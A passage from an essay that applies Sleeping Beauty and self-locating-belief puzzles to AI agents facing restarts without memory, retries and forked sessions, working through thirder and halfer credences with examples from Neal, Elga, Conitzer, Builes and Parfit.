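|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.500 |
| One random bit | 1/2 | 0.400 |
| One random decimal digit | 1/10 | 0.345 |
| A session number of 32 random hexadecimal digits | about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.333 |

Cisewski and colleagues condition on this kind of fact. They obtain a range of credences in Heads by varying what Beauty sees, and they trace the dispute between halfers and thirders to different assumptions about her evidence. Barlow objects that they condition on the fact that *some* waking has red paper, when Beauty learns the more specific fact that *this* waking has it. If the colors vary independently from day to day, "some waking is red" and "some waking is blue" can both be true, so the credences that follow from them do not combine into one consistent credence before she looks. When no color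 can appear twice in the same history, as with Titelbaum's papers, conditioning on either fact gives exactly the thirder's result.

In the second row of the table, the agent ends up at 0.4 whether the bit is 0 or 1, so it knows before reading the bit that it will drop from 0.5. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues against this way of updating, in which beliefs about the world respond only to the part of the evidence that isn't about one's own position. The double-halfer also updates this way when applying the halfer rule afresh. The error is easier to see when the number of runs is fixed. A harness always starts two runs of a task and gives each a random bit. One run reads a 1 and considers whether the two bits match. The probability is 1/2, since the other bit is independent. But the rule uses only the evidence that some run reads a 1, which rules out two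 0s and leaves three equally likely cases, one of which is a match. The rule therefore gives 1/3, and it also gives 1/3 if the run reads a 0.

Neal's method avoids this problem as long as there is enough detail to make an exact repeat very unlikely. He argues that this will hold for people in any realistic version of the experiment, and that perfectly identical wakings may be impossible in principle. For software, identical wakings are easy to arrange. Barlow suggests that using AI observers would remove some quibbles about the original experiment, because researchers could control exactly what the AIs observe and erase their memories completely. If a harness starts every run with the same text and no session number, the first call to the model has no incidental detail.

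An agent that followed Neal's method would then start at 1/2. As it worked, random sampling of its output would add detail to its context, and after a few paragraphs a second run would almost certainly have written something different. The agent's credence would by then have drifted to 1/3, although its choice of words is not evidence of how many runs there are. The thirder rule avoids this drift by giving 1/3 throughout, provided that two runs of the same computation count as two, which is a separate question.

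Only details that vary between runs affect how the agent divides its credence. A date that both runs share has no effect, and neither does a session number that the harness copies with the rest of the context. An agent that knows the schedule may be able to tell from the time of day which run it is in. Otherwise the time is another arbitrary detail, like the position of the fly.

### What a halfer can say about the detail

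A halfer can agree with Barlow that the evidence is about this waking and use that point to defend his own view. He first divides his credence among the wakings, giving 1/2 to the Heads waking and 1/4 to each Tails waking, and then updates on the color of the paper. This waking had a 1/2 chance of being a red one whichever way the coin landed, so red paper leaves Heads at 1/2. So does any amount of random text in an agent's context. Barlow's formal version of the halfer view works this way.

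According to Neal, the halfer has to reason as if each waking had a unique *essence*, so that a second waking would not have given this one another chance to occur. Neal finds this assumption contrived. It also means the halfer must decide beforehand which wakings to divide his credence among, a set philosophers call the *reference class*.

To show the difficulty, Neal adds a Prince who sleeps in the same room as Beauty and undergoes the same memory loss, but the researchers wake him on both days whatever the coin does. When he wakes, he sees that Beauty is awake too. The probability of this was 1/2 on Heads, since Beauty would have been asleep on Tuesday, and 1 on Tails, so he gives Heads 1/3. Beauty can discuss everything with him and has the same information, yet as a halfer she gives Heads 1/2. If both use a reference class containing his wakings and hers, both give Heads 2/5. If they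 add the wakings of a large number of other people, both give almost exactly 1/3. A halfer agent would likewise have to decide whether its reference class included only runs of its own task or all runs on the same servers, and its credence would depend on that choice.

Barlow describes a sharper disagreement in an example he credits to Pittard. The researchers pick one of four sleepers at random as the Waker. During the night they wake the Waker three times, each time with a different one of the other sleepers, and everyone forgets each waking. Anna wakes with Beth. One of them must be the Waker, and by symmetry each should give herself 1/2. The halfer calculation leaves Anna's credence that she is the Waker at its original 1/4, so she must give Beth 3/4, and by the same reasoning Beth gives Anna 3/4. They still disagree after sharing everything they know. Pittard remains a halfer despite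 this result.

A person can face the same question without losing any memory. In Neal's Sailor's Child problem, a sailor visits two women in different ports, both of whom want a child by him. He tosses a coin and has a child with each woman on Tails, but on Heads only with the one whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. One of his children knows all this except the order of the cities. The child's own mother was certain to have a child on Tails and had a probability of 1/2 on Heads, so the child should give Heads a credence of 1/3. The mother, who existed before the toss, would reason in the same way. Neal compares Beauty's wakings to children of the Beauty who went to sleep on Sunday. A halfer could deny the parallel, because the two possible children are different people with different mothers, and nothing in Beauty's case corresponds to a mother who might have had no child.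 Beauty and the Prince is harder to dismiss because the companion is in the room with Beauty.

### One run or a thousand

The main objection to the thirder rule is that it makes an agent far too confident that there are many copies of it. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its harness has started one run of the task or 1,000 runs with identical contexts. The thirder rule gives each possible run a weight of 1/2, so the single run has weight 1/2 and the 1,000 runs have a combined weight of 500. The agent must therefore assign a credence of 1,000/1,001 to there being 1,000 runs before it has looked at any evidence.

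Evidence against the larger number of runs may then barely lower the agent's credence in it. If a status page that is wrong one time in a hundred shows a single active run, the agent still has a credence of about 0.91 that there are a thousand active runs. The agent can be confident in the larger number even if it was unlikely at the start. In an example from *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, a coin has a 99 percent chance of landing Heads, but Tails leads to 9,900 wakings, so under the thirder rule Beauty is 99 percent sure of Tails.

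The objection comes from cosmology, where Bostrom imagined a Presumptuous Philosopher who prefers whichever theory contains more observers and dismisses experiments that point the other way. Barlow notes that thirder reasoning, with some plausible extensions, would make an observer certain, without any observations, that the universe is infinite. Jäger (2021) argues in *Immortal Beauty* that if the thirder answer is right, a person should in some cases be confident of her own reincarnation merely because she is alive.

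The disagreement depends partly on how the agent came to be asking the question. A lottery example from Jäger's reply to a different argument about reincarnation helps to show this. There are 100 tickets and either one winner or ten. The organiser picks a winning ticket at random and announces number 34. This is no evidence about how many winners there are, because the organiser was certain to announce some winner, and the probability that it would be 34 is 1/100 in both cases. If a player had chosen ticket 34 beforehand and then found that it had won, the odds would favour ten winners by ten to one, because the ticket was ten times as likely to win if there were ten winners. Halfers treat the agent's run like the announced ticket, as one drawn from the runs that exist, while thirders treat it like the player's ticket, as one that might not have come up at all.

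In his own reply, Neal distinguishes two kinds of case. In the first, the theories give the universe the same size but differ in how densely observers fill it, and he thinks the thirder's answer is right. An equivalent case is a computing cluster with exactly 1,000 slots, each with a small monitoring program, where the harness starts the task either in one slot at random or in all of them. A monitor that finds the task running in its slot should favour "all" by 1,000 to 1, because finding it there was certain if the task was started in every slot and had a probability of 1/1,000 if it was started in only one. The agent in the slot has the same information and no reason to disagree. In the second kind of case, the theories differ in the size of the universe, or here in the number of slots. There is then no fixed set of monitors for comparison, and Neal thinks nothing clear follows from such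 examples.

Barlow accepts that the Presumptuous Philosopher is a problem for thirders but considers the halfer's problems more immediate and fundamental. That judgment is fair for agents, because their designers usually know the limits of their machines. The thirder rule needs such a limit because if an agent takes seriously a series of hypotheses with ever more runs, and the hypotheses' probabilities shrink too slowly, the sum in the rule becomes infinite and the rule gives no answer.

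Unlike a cosmologist, an agent may also have records to compare with the result. If an operator starts 100 single-run jobs and 100 jobs of 1,000 runs, only 100 of the 100,100 runs are alone. An agent that reported a credence of 1,000/1,001 on every run that it was in a 1,000-run job would match the proportion of runs in such jobs, though a halfer would point out that half of the jobs had only one run. The figure looks extreme largely because the agent began by treating the two kinds of job as equally common. If only one job in a thousand uses 1,000 runs, the same rule gives a credence of about 1/2.

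The starting probabilities must therefore come from a count of jobs. If the operator's records show that half of all *runs* belong to large jobs, that figure already includes the extra weight for large jobs, and an agent that applied the thirder rule to it would add that weight twice.

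## Restarts without memory

When a harness restarts an unattended job from its first prompt, the agent is in nearly the same position as Sleeping Beauty. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that developers usually build agents to take a task, carry it out and then reset, discarding what they learned. This lets a designer treat the past as irrelevant. But if a job breaks off halfway and starts again, the new run may inherit a half-completed purchase it knows nothing about.

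Restarts are often automatic. Kubernetes' *Jobs* describes a system for running programs across many machines. If a program running a one-off task fails or its machine reboots, the system starts it again, by default up to six more times. Developers must therefore write programs that can cope with temporary files, locks and incomplete output from earlier runs. If the program is a harness that keeps the agent's context only in working memory, every attempt begins with only the first prompt.

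The table matches this case to Elga's, along with a driving system that Conitzer describes.

| Element | Sleeping Beauty | Restarted job | Driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | A fair toss | Whether each attempt crashes | Whether the driver is careful or careless |
| Waking | The researchers wake her | The harness calls the model with the first prompt | The system takes over from the driver |
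| Drug | Makes her forget the waking | The new attempt starts without the old context | The system keeps no record of the call |
| Waking day | Monday or Tuesday | First, second or later attempt | First or second call |
| Briefing | On Sunday, before she sleeps | None, unless the prompt includes one | Whatever its designers built in |

In the restarted job, a crash plays the role of both the coin and the drug in Elga's experiment, because it causes another attempt and erases the record of the current one. The crash happens after the attempt has begun, just as the coin toss follows the first awakening in the version where the researchers toss the coin on Monday night.

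### A driving system that keeps no records

Conitzer gives the example of a driving system in a footnote for readers who don't care for philosophical puzzles. A car has software that takes over only in certain dangerous situations and keeps no record of doing so. Half the cars have careful drivers, who will get into such a situation once, and half have careless drivers, who will get into one twice. The problem is what probability the software should assign to the driver being careful when it takes over. Conitzer notes that the answer may well affect how the software should drive.

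If the software considers only its own car, the thirder rule gives a probability of 1/3 that the driver is careful, and the halfer rule gives 1/2. But "half the cars" describes a fleet. Among 200 cars there would be 300 calls, 100 of them in cars with careful drivers. If the halfer assumes the current call could be any call in the fleet, he has a single history, divides his credence equally among its 300 calls, and also gets 1/3. His answer depends on the reference class, as it did for Neal's Beauty and Prince.

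A second version leaves less room for that choice. Conitzer's lecture slides *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall* describe cheap highway sensors that neither communicate nor remember anything. A deer typically sets off a sensor twice and a bird once. Over a season with 100 birds and 100 deer, a single sensor would go off about 300 times, and all of these occasions belong to one history. Both rules then give a probability of about 1/3 that a sensor that has just gone off has detected a bird. The halfer's answer of 1/2 requires an experiment that happens only once, but software often does the same thing many times.

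The driving system mainly needs information about its history, because a careless driver requires the same caution on either call. The billing agent mainly needs information about where it is in its history.

### Three attempts at one message

Suppose a job consists of sending one message to a customer. Each attempt crashes with probability 0.2, whatever happened on the others, and the harness makes at most three attempts. The agent knows these figures but remembers nothing from one attempt to the next. There are three ways the job can go:

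| What happens | Probability | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt finishes | 0.8 | 1 |
| The first crashes and the second finishes | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 2 |
| The first two crash | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 3 |

The third attempt may finish or crash, but there is no fourth either way.

Under the thirder rule, each attempt has the combined probability of the histories that contain it. The first attempt occurs in all of them, so its weight is 1. The second has weight 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, and the third has 0.04. These add up to 1.24, and dividing by that total gives:

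- first attempt: 1 ÷ 1.24 = 0.806
- second attempt: 0.2 ÷ 1.24 = 0.161
- third attempt: 0.04 ÷ 1.24 = 0.032

Under the halfer rule, each history keeps its probability and shares it among its own attempts:

- first attempt: 0.8 + 0.16/2 + 0.04/3 = 0.893
- second attempt: 0.16/2 + 0.04/3 = 0.093
- third attempt: 0.04/3 = 0.013

Allowing more attempts makes little difference, because long runs of crashes are rare. With a limit of seven, the default in Kubernetes, the thirder's credence in a first attempt is 0.800 and the halfer's is still 0.893.

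Repeating the job affects the halfer's credence more. If the harness runs the same job on two nights with identical text, his credence that this is the first attempt of its night falls to 0.861. As the number of nights grows, it approaches the thirder's 0.806, for the same reason as with the roadside sensor.

### Looking for traces of earlier attempts

Now suppose the agent checks the sent-messages folder before it acts and finds no message to this customer. Each crashed attempt had a 0.9 chance of leaving a visible message there, and nobody else sends messages to this customer.

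On a first attempt, the agent was certain to see no traces of earlier attempts. On a second, the chance of seeing none was 0.1, since the one earlier attempt would have to leave nothing visible. On a third, it was 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The agent multiplies its credence in each attempt by the matching chance, then divides by the sum of the products. For the thirder, the products are 0.806, 0.0161 and 0.0003, which add up to 0.823, so the credence in a first attempt rises to 0.806 ÷ 0.823, or about 0.98. For the halfer, the products are 0.893, 0.0093 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.903, so the credence in a first attempt rises to about 0.99.

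| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder, before looking | 0.806 | 0.161 | 0.032 |
| Halfer, before looking | 0.893 | 0.093 | 0.013 |
| Chance of seeing no message | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Thirder, after looking | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| Halfer, after looking | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

This calculation updates the halfer's credences by ordinary conditionalization, as Lewis would. A double-halfer applies the halfer rule afresh. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, gives a formula for this, which he takes from the philosopher Briggs:

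Cr(*X*) = Cr\*(*X* | *E*\*)

Here *X* is any claim about what the world is like, Cr is the agent's present credence and Cr\* is its rational prior credence. *E*\* is the strongest claim that follows from the agent's evidence and concerns only the world, not the agent's place in it. In this case *E*\* is just the claim that some attempt at the job finds no message. The first attempt was bound to find none, so *E*\* is true in all three histories and they keep their probabilities of 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04. Within each history, however, a later attempt now counts only if nothing earlier left a visible message. Dividing each history's probability among the attempts that still count gives the first attempt a probability of 0.990, which agrees with the table.

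In this example, checking the folder affects the probability of being on a later attempt more than the choice of rule does. Checking cuts that probability about tenfold under either rule, while switching from the thirder rule to the halfer rule cuts it by slightly less than half.

The benefit depends on how likely an earlier attempt is to have left something the agent can see. If the chance were 0.5 instead of 0.9, an empty folder would raise the credence in a first attempt to about 0.90 for the thirder and 0.95 for the halfer. If the agent's mail tool cannot search sent messages, as in the original invoice case, the chance is zero and the agent learns nothing from seeing no message.

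If the folder shows no message from a crashed attempt, the attempt may have sent nothing, or the folder may be missing the message. If the folder is complete, the agent can see whether a message went to the customer without working out which attempt it is on.

Under these assumptions, an agent that found a message could rule out a first attempt. If there were also a 1 percent chance that a colleague had sent the same message by hand, a thirder would still have a credence of about 0.04 in a first attempt and a halfer about 0.08, though the customer would already have the message, whoever had sent it.

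Other traces are harder to interpret. Suppose the agent finds a lock, a marker that a program leaves to show that it is using a file. The lock shows that there has been another run, but that run may have crashed or may still be working. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the same program may sometimes start twice even when the settings call for a single copy and no restarts within it.

### An agent with no Sunday

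Beauty learns the rules of the experiment on Sunday and still remembers them after taking the drug, but a restarted agent may never have learned any rules. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* models the sleeper as passing through one state just before the experiment, one on waking and one afterward, but the agent's own history may begin with the waking state.

The usual argument for 1/2 says that Beauty should keep her Sunday credence because she has learned nothing relevant since then. An agent with no equivalent of Sunday has no earlier credence to keep. The conflict Elga describes with the Reflection Principle also disappears, because no earlier agent expects its credence to change. Both rules can still be applied if the agent has probabilities for the possible histories. The Cr\* in Builes's formula need not be a credence that anyone held the day before.

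Builes defends Time-Slice Rationality, the view that what someone ought to believe now does not directly depend on what she believed at other times. This suits an agent that starts with only its weights and a prompt. Builes argues that people who accept the view should be double-halfers. Someone who tries to minimise her own total error arrives at 1/3 if she wakes twice herself, but 1/2 if the second waking belongs to a duplicate. Her answer then depends on who counts as the same person, which Time-Slice Rationality rules out. Scoring every run separately also favours 1/3, but an operator who does this need not decide whether the runs are one agent. The argument therefore gives an operator less reason to prefer the halfer rule.

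The agent can draw its probabilities from its training, its prompt and its environment. It may have learned in training that programs crash and that harnesses retry them, but probably not how often this particular harness does so. The prompt can describe the arrangement, and the environment may contain evidence such as a crash report or a settings file. If the agent still can't tell how the harness works, it has to include several possibilities in its calculation. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* does the same for a sleeper who doesn't know when the researchers will toss the coin, adding histories to cover both arrangements.

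Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the harness makes up to three attempts, as before, or stops after one. The thirder's weights for the second and third attempts are then halved, and the total falls from 1.24 to 1.12. The thirder's credence in a first attempt is 1 ÷ 1.12 = 0.893, which to three decimal places is also the halfer's answer when the agent is certain that the harness retries. With the same doubt about the harness, the halfer's credence rises to 0.947. If the agent then finds a message that only an earlier attempt could have sent, it learns both that this is not the first attempt and that the harness retries.

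A few lines in the prompt can inform an agent about possible resets, much as Sleeping Beauty is told about the experiment on Sunday, except that the agent reads them at every waking. For example, Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a directory of notes that a Claude model can keep between sessions. When a developer adds the tool, the system automatically adds an instruction to look in the directory before doing anything else, along with the warning "ASSUME INTERRUPTION: Your context window might be reset at any moment". The agent can learn from the warning that there may be other wakings, which gives it a reason to look for earlier work. It could not derive 0.806 or 0.893, because the warning includes no crash rate or limit on attempts.

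### Which runs count, and how many there are

Unlike Beauty, an agent can sometimes affect how many times it wakes. Kubernetes can stop a program that exceeds a memory limit. Suppose an agent's first step is to load a very large file, which raises the probability that each attempt crashes from 0.2 to 0.9. With at most three attempts, the thirder's total becomes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the credence that this is the first attempt falls from 0.806 to 0.369. The halfer's falls from 0.893 to 0.415. The agent therefore needs some idea of what it tends to do in this situation before it can work out which attempt it is probably on.

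Stopping can also lead to more attempts. An agent that is unsure whether it has already sent the message may stop and report an error so that a person can investigate. A harness that retries after errors will then restart the agent with the same prompt, and the agent may well stop again for the same reason. With the default limit in Kubernetes, this can happen seven times before the retries end.

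The crashes in the worked example were independent, but a faulty setting or a damaged input file can make every attempt fail. Suppose 1 percent of jobs have such a fault and use all seven attempts, while the rest finish on the first. A thirder agent's credence that it is in a faulty job should be 0.07 ÷ (0.99 + 0.07), or about 0.066, while the halfer rule gives 0.01. An agent that finds traces of several failed attempts has good reason to suspect the input rather than bad luck.

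An agent can wake repeatedly without ever crashing. Anthropic mentions developers who use scripts to keep an agent working in a loop. If the script supplies the same prompt each time and the agent keeps no notes, the runs may be indistinguishable to the agent at the start.

An agent working out which run it is in should count only runs whose context so far matches its own. Most sessions with the same model have different prompts, so the agent can rule them out. For example, an agent that has just read an instruction to bill a particular customer for a particular amount knows that it is not in a session about a poem. For a specific job, the matching runs may be only the retries. Treating the end of training as the Sunday in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and every new session as another waking, would therefore include many sessions that the agent can already rule out.

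### What will reach the next attempt

An agent on any of the three attempts in the worked example should consider that it may crash too. The thirder's credence that the present attempt will crash is 0.2, the same as the crash rate. The halfer's, before looking in the folder, is 0.109:

- Of two attempts, one crashed: 0.16 × 1/2 = 0.080
- Of three attempts, two crashed: 0.032 × 2/3 = 0.021
- Of three attempts, all crashed: 0.008 × 1 = 0.008

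The halfer figure is lower because it averages within each job, and most jobs have a single attempt, which did not crash. The disagreement remains even if the folder is empty. The thirder's credence in a crash stays at 0.2, while the halfer's is 0.105 under Lewis's way of updating and 0.192 if the halfer rule is reapplied. Since a fifth of all attempts crash, an agent using Lewis's figure would underestimate its risk on this attempt by almost half. To estimate that risk, the agent needs a record of past crashes more than it needs the folder.

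If there is another attempt, it will start from the first prompt, so the agent should expect nothing in its present context to carry over unless it is saved outside the agent state, in a place where the next run will look. Deciding to remember something, or reasoning carefully about it, does not change what the next run knows.

For software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist before the main work begins. Later sessions start by reading these files, and each session updates the log before it ends. An agent that finds a log in the directory can tell that it is not in the first session. An empty directory is weaker evidence that the session is the first, because an earlier session may have crashed before writing anything or somebody may have deleted old files.

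A crash also leaves the agent no time to update its notes at the end, so the memory tool comes with an instruction to record progress during the work. The agent can still crash after sending a message but before noting it, and the session logs that harnesses keep have the same gap. If the agent writes the note first, the note may describe a message that never went out, so the next run should check the sent folder when it finds the note.

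Designers sometimes want the agent to forget. Conitzer points out that a system acting for several users can cause privacy and security problems if it remembers everything indefinitely, and may also fail to act in a particular user's interest. Retrying one customer's job requires much less than a full memory. In the worked example, the next attempt would need only a record that the message for this job has been sent, with no customer details.

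## Forked sessions

When a crashed job is restarted, normally only one attempt runs at a time. After a fork, two or more runs continue at the same time, and each remembers everything from before the fork. An operator can also announce a fork in advance, so the agent may ask what it will see next as well as which run it is in now. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the other.

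Suppose a coding agent knows at 11:59 that its harness will fork the session at noon. One branch will get an instruction to run the program's tests. The other will get an instruction to list the project's files, and the harness will delete that branch after one minute.

At 11:59 the agent can ask whether it will see the test results. It knows the whole history, and its present information fits only one point in that history, so it is certain about both the world and its place in it. At noon it can ask which branch it is in. Two points in the same history now fit its information, so the thirder and halfer rules both give each branch probability 1/2. The agent learns which branch it is in when it reads its instruction.

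### How long the uncertainty lasts

A language model reads text in small units called *tokens*. A branch remains unsure of its place until it reads a token that it can connect with only one branch. In most forks this happens before the model writes anything. In Anthropic's login example, the fork and the original get separate prompts. If the harness adds each prompt to the history before it calls the model, neither branch has to act without knowing its task. A branch can't tell from its prompt whether it is the original or the copy, but it seldom needs to know.

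Parallel workers with identical prompts stay uncertain for longer. Suppose a harness forks a session into eight workers and tells each to start a test server on port 8080, or on the next free port if another worker has taken it. Each worker begins with a credence of 1/8 that it will be the first to get a port. A worker that finds 8080 taken can rule out first place, which leaves a credence of 1/7 for each of the other seven places. If it then gets port 8083, it knows that it was fourth.

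Random sampling soon makes the workers' contexts differ as well, but the random wording doesn't tell a worker its number.

*General learned delegation by clones* (2026) describes *SELFCEST*, a method that trains a model to start clones with the same weights in separate contexts and to divide its budget of text among them. A clone can identify which one it is from the start if it receives its own piece of the work, but not if all the clones receive the same request.

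### What to expect before a fork

Philosophers agree about what will happen in each branch, but they have given several answers to the question of what the agent at 11:59 should expect for itself.

| Position | Will the agent see the test results? | Will the harness delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/2 |
| Certainty of both (Greaves) | Certainly, in one branch | Certainly, in the other |
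| Two overlapping persons (Lewis) | One of two sessions already under way will | The other will be the one it deletes |
| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | There is nothing to add to what each branch will see | The same, and the deletion is a small loss |

The first answer assumes that the agent will continue as exactly one of the branches and that nothing favours either. In the forum post *Iterated Sleeping Beauty and Copied Minds*, LucidFox takes this view and gives each branch a probability of 1/2, but adds "whatever that means". The doubt is reasonable because, while anybody can look at a coin after it is tossed, a complete record of both branches would not show that the agent had become one of them and not the other.

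One commenter on the post imagines a hundred copies, with one activated each day. The hundredth copy can hardly be surprised to learn that it is the hundredth, because it already knew there would be one, so the commenter anticipates every copy's experiences with probability 1. He or she also imagines a lottery in which a million copies of one person hold all the tickets, and doubts that even the winning copy could be surprised. Another commenter replies that the original can be certain that a descendant will win, but that each descendant, once he realises he is one of many, is unsure whether he is the winner. Both commenters can be right, because the first is describing the time before the copying and the second the time after it.

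In 2004, Hilary Greaves applied the certainty view to decision-making under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch. A person who knows this has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement, but she can still care about some of her successors more than others. Greaves treats the weights in the person's decisions as measures of how much she cares about each successor, not as chances.

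Suppose the coding agent has time at 11:59 for only one more task. It could list the known test failures, which would save the testing branch 20 minutes, or sort its notes on the files, which would save the other branch half a minute. If the agent cares equally about the two branches, the list is worth 1/2 × 20 = 10 minutes and the notes are worth 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 minutes. An agent that treated each 1/2 as its chance of ending up in that branch would get the same figures, so its choice would not show which view it held. In the quantum case, physics gives each branch a weight, and Greaves argues that the agent's concern for a branch should match that weight. A harness provides no such weights, so the agent's designers would have to choose them.

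David Lewis, in *Survival and Identity* (1976), took a person to be a series of momentary stages linked by memory and other mental connections. When somebody divides, there are two such series, which share every stage before the division. On this view, two sessions were already under way at 11:59, like two bus routes that run along the same street before they separate. Simon Saunders and David Wallace later used Lewis's account to argue that someone about to divide can be uncertain which of the two persons she is. Their argument does not seem to help the coding agent, because one computation produces every word before noon and no thought at 11:59 belongs to only one of the sessions.

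Derek Parfit objected to Lewis with a case much like the deleted branch, in which one of the two persons dies soon after the division and the other lives for years. If both wanted to survive, one of them did not get what they wanted, even though the stage that had the desire was followed by a long life. Lewis replied that a shared stage cannot wish for only one of the persons who share it to survive. It can only have the plural wish "let us survive", and the weaker form of that wish is satisfied if at least one of them does.

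On Parfit's own view, neither successor is the person who divided, because one person cannot be two people and neither has the better claim. He argued that division is still not as bad as death, because what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and both successors have it. *Reasons and Persons* (1984) includes a case in which a scanner on Earth transmits a traveller's exact pattern to Mars, where a machine builds a replica. The scanner also damages the traveller's heart, so he will die within days while the replica lives on. Parfit concluded that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. The deleted branch is in the traveller's position, with a minute left instead of a few days. The testing branch inherits everything except what the deleted branch wrote during that minute, which the harness could save to a file.

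### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* gives the best-known argument for equal credence after a fork. Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation, and that Dup is reading the same message. It will treat Dup well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or Dup, and should therefore surrender.

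An operator could set up something similar by forking a session, then connecting one branch to the real mail server and the other to a test server that gives identical replies.

Dr. Evil can't use his memories of growing up as Dr. Evil to tell whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because he knows that Dup has the same memories. Elga had already used a restricted principle of indifference for the two Tails wakings in Sleeping Beauty. In the Dr. Evil paper, he tries to derive that principle, using an example about a man called Al.

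While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. In the morning both men wake in states that neither can distinguish from the other's. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences on waking:

1. His credence in heads should be 10 percent, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. It should still be 10 percent on the assumption that he is Al, because the toss has no effect on who he is.
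3. It should also be 10 percent on the assumption that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second and third claims compare "heads and Al" with two alternatives, "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate". Since the result is 10 percent both times, the two alternatives are equally likely. Tails has 90 percent in total, so each gets 45 percent. By the second claim, "heads and Al" is then 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 5 + 45 = 50 percent.

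The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which Al wakes if the coin landed heads, the duplicate wakes if it landed tails, and the other man stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that the assumption in the third claim is true, and Elga argues that this man has no more information about the coin than Al had the night before. For readers who doubt that this variant is comparable to the original case, Elga changes it so that both men wake and the researchers put one into a coma five minutes later. He then reduces the delay to zero.

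Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this reasoning is circular. The man who wakes has lost the information that he is Al, and he has learned that his identity now depends entirely on the coin. If he had some other reason to think he was probably Al, waking would be evidence for heads. Let *a* be his credence in being Al before he takes into account that only one man woke. Then:

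credence in heads = 0.1*a* ÷ [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)]

The result is 10 percent if *a* is 0.5, as Elga says, but 50 percent if *a* is 0.9. Azhar and colleagues conclude that the third claim holds only for someone who already accepts equal credence. They still regard equal credence as a reasonable default when nothing favours either identity. Elga replied to them in correspondence that the third claim could be a premise that is appealing in its own right. They accept that this would remove the circularity but do not find the premise appealing.

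The best-known objection, which also rejects the default, is an older one from Weatherson (2005). *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* argues that indifference principles rest on a confusion of risk with uncertainty. A coin toss is a risk because there is good reason to assign it a particular probability. Al is merely uncertain who he is, which gives him no reason to choose 1/2 over another number. As Azhar and colleagues summarise the objection, the toss becomes uncertain too once it is tied to his identity, and a range of credences may suit him better than a single one.

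For forked sessions, counting runs can answer much of this. Suppose a harness copies a session 1,000 times. Each time, it resumes the original with probability 0.1 and the copy otherwise, leaving the other branch on disk. About 100 of the resumed sessions will be originals. An agent that began with *a* = 0.9 would report a 50 percent chance of heads in all 1,000. Its credences would be consistent, but heads would have occurred only about a tenth of the time. The operator can make this comparison without assuming that the original and the copy are equally likely. Forks of this kind are seldom unique, though a halfer or thirder could still ask why a frequency over many jobs should govern a fork that happens only once.

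Elga's principle applies only within a single history, so it does not settle how seriously an agent should take an unverified message about duplicates. Suppose an agent gives 1 percent credence to a claim that 99 copies of it are running in a test environment. Under the halfer rule, its credence in being one of those copies is 0.01 × 99/100, or about 1 percent. Under the thirder rule, it is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1), or almost 50 percent.

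Elga is uneasy about another consequence, that the fate of the Earth would depend on who could make more copies of Dr. Evil's brain. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. When he received the message, he would think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that faced torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could then make millions more that faced torture for surrendering.

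### Carrying beliefs across a fork

Elga's argument applies to a moment after the fork and does not cover how the agent gets from its earlier beliefs to its later ones. Ordinary conditionalization is not enough to account for that change, because "it is 11:59" was true when the agent believed it and is false at noon.

Wolfgang Schwarz proposed a rule for updating beliefs when an agent splits in *Belief Update across Fission* (2015). The agent first shifts its credence in each possibility to that possibility's successor, then conditions on its new evidence. In a fork, a possibility has two successors, so the agent also needs a way to divide the credence between them.

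The choice matters even when each branch can tell which branch it is. Suppose the harness tosses a fair coin. On Heads, it does not fork the session and sends the instruction "run the tests". On Tails, it forks the session and sends "run the tests" to one branch and "list the files" to the other. The agent now reads "run the tests".

| | Successors share the credence | Each successor inherits all of it |
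|---|---|---|
| No fork, run the tests | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fork, run the tests | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Fork, list the files | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Credence in no fork after reading "run the tests" | 2/3 | 1/2 |

(The right-hand column adds up to more than 1 until the agent rescales it.)

If the successors share the credence equally, the agent becomes more confident that there was no fork when it reads the instruction. Sharing the credence treats the fork like a random draw that might have sent the agent to the other branch. An agent that expects each branch with probability 1/2 beforehand, and then updates in the ordinary way, must reach the same answer. If each successor inherits the full credence, the agent ends up with credence 1/2 that there was no fork, as it would under the thirder rule.

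Over 200 jobs, about 200 sessions would read the instruction to run the tests, 100 of them in jobs that forked. This count matches the figure of 1/2, not 2/3. Only one session in each job reads the instruction, so counting jobs and counting sessions give the same result. The halfer's objection from Sleeping Beauty, that counting sessions gives a forked job two chances to be represented, therefore does not apply here.

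### Two forks in a row

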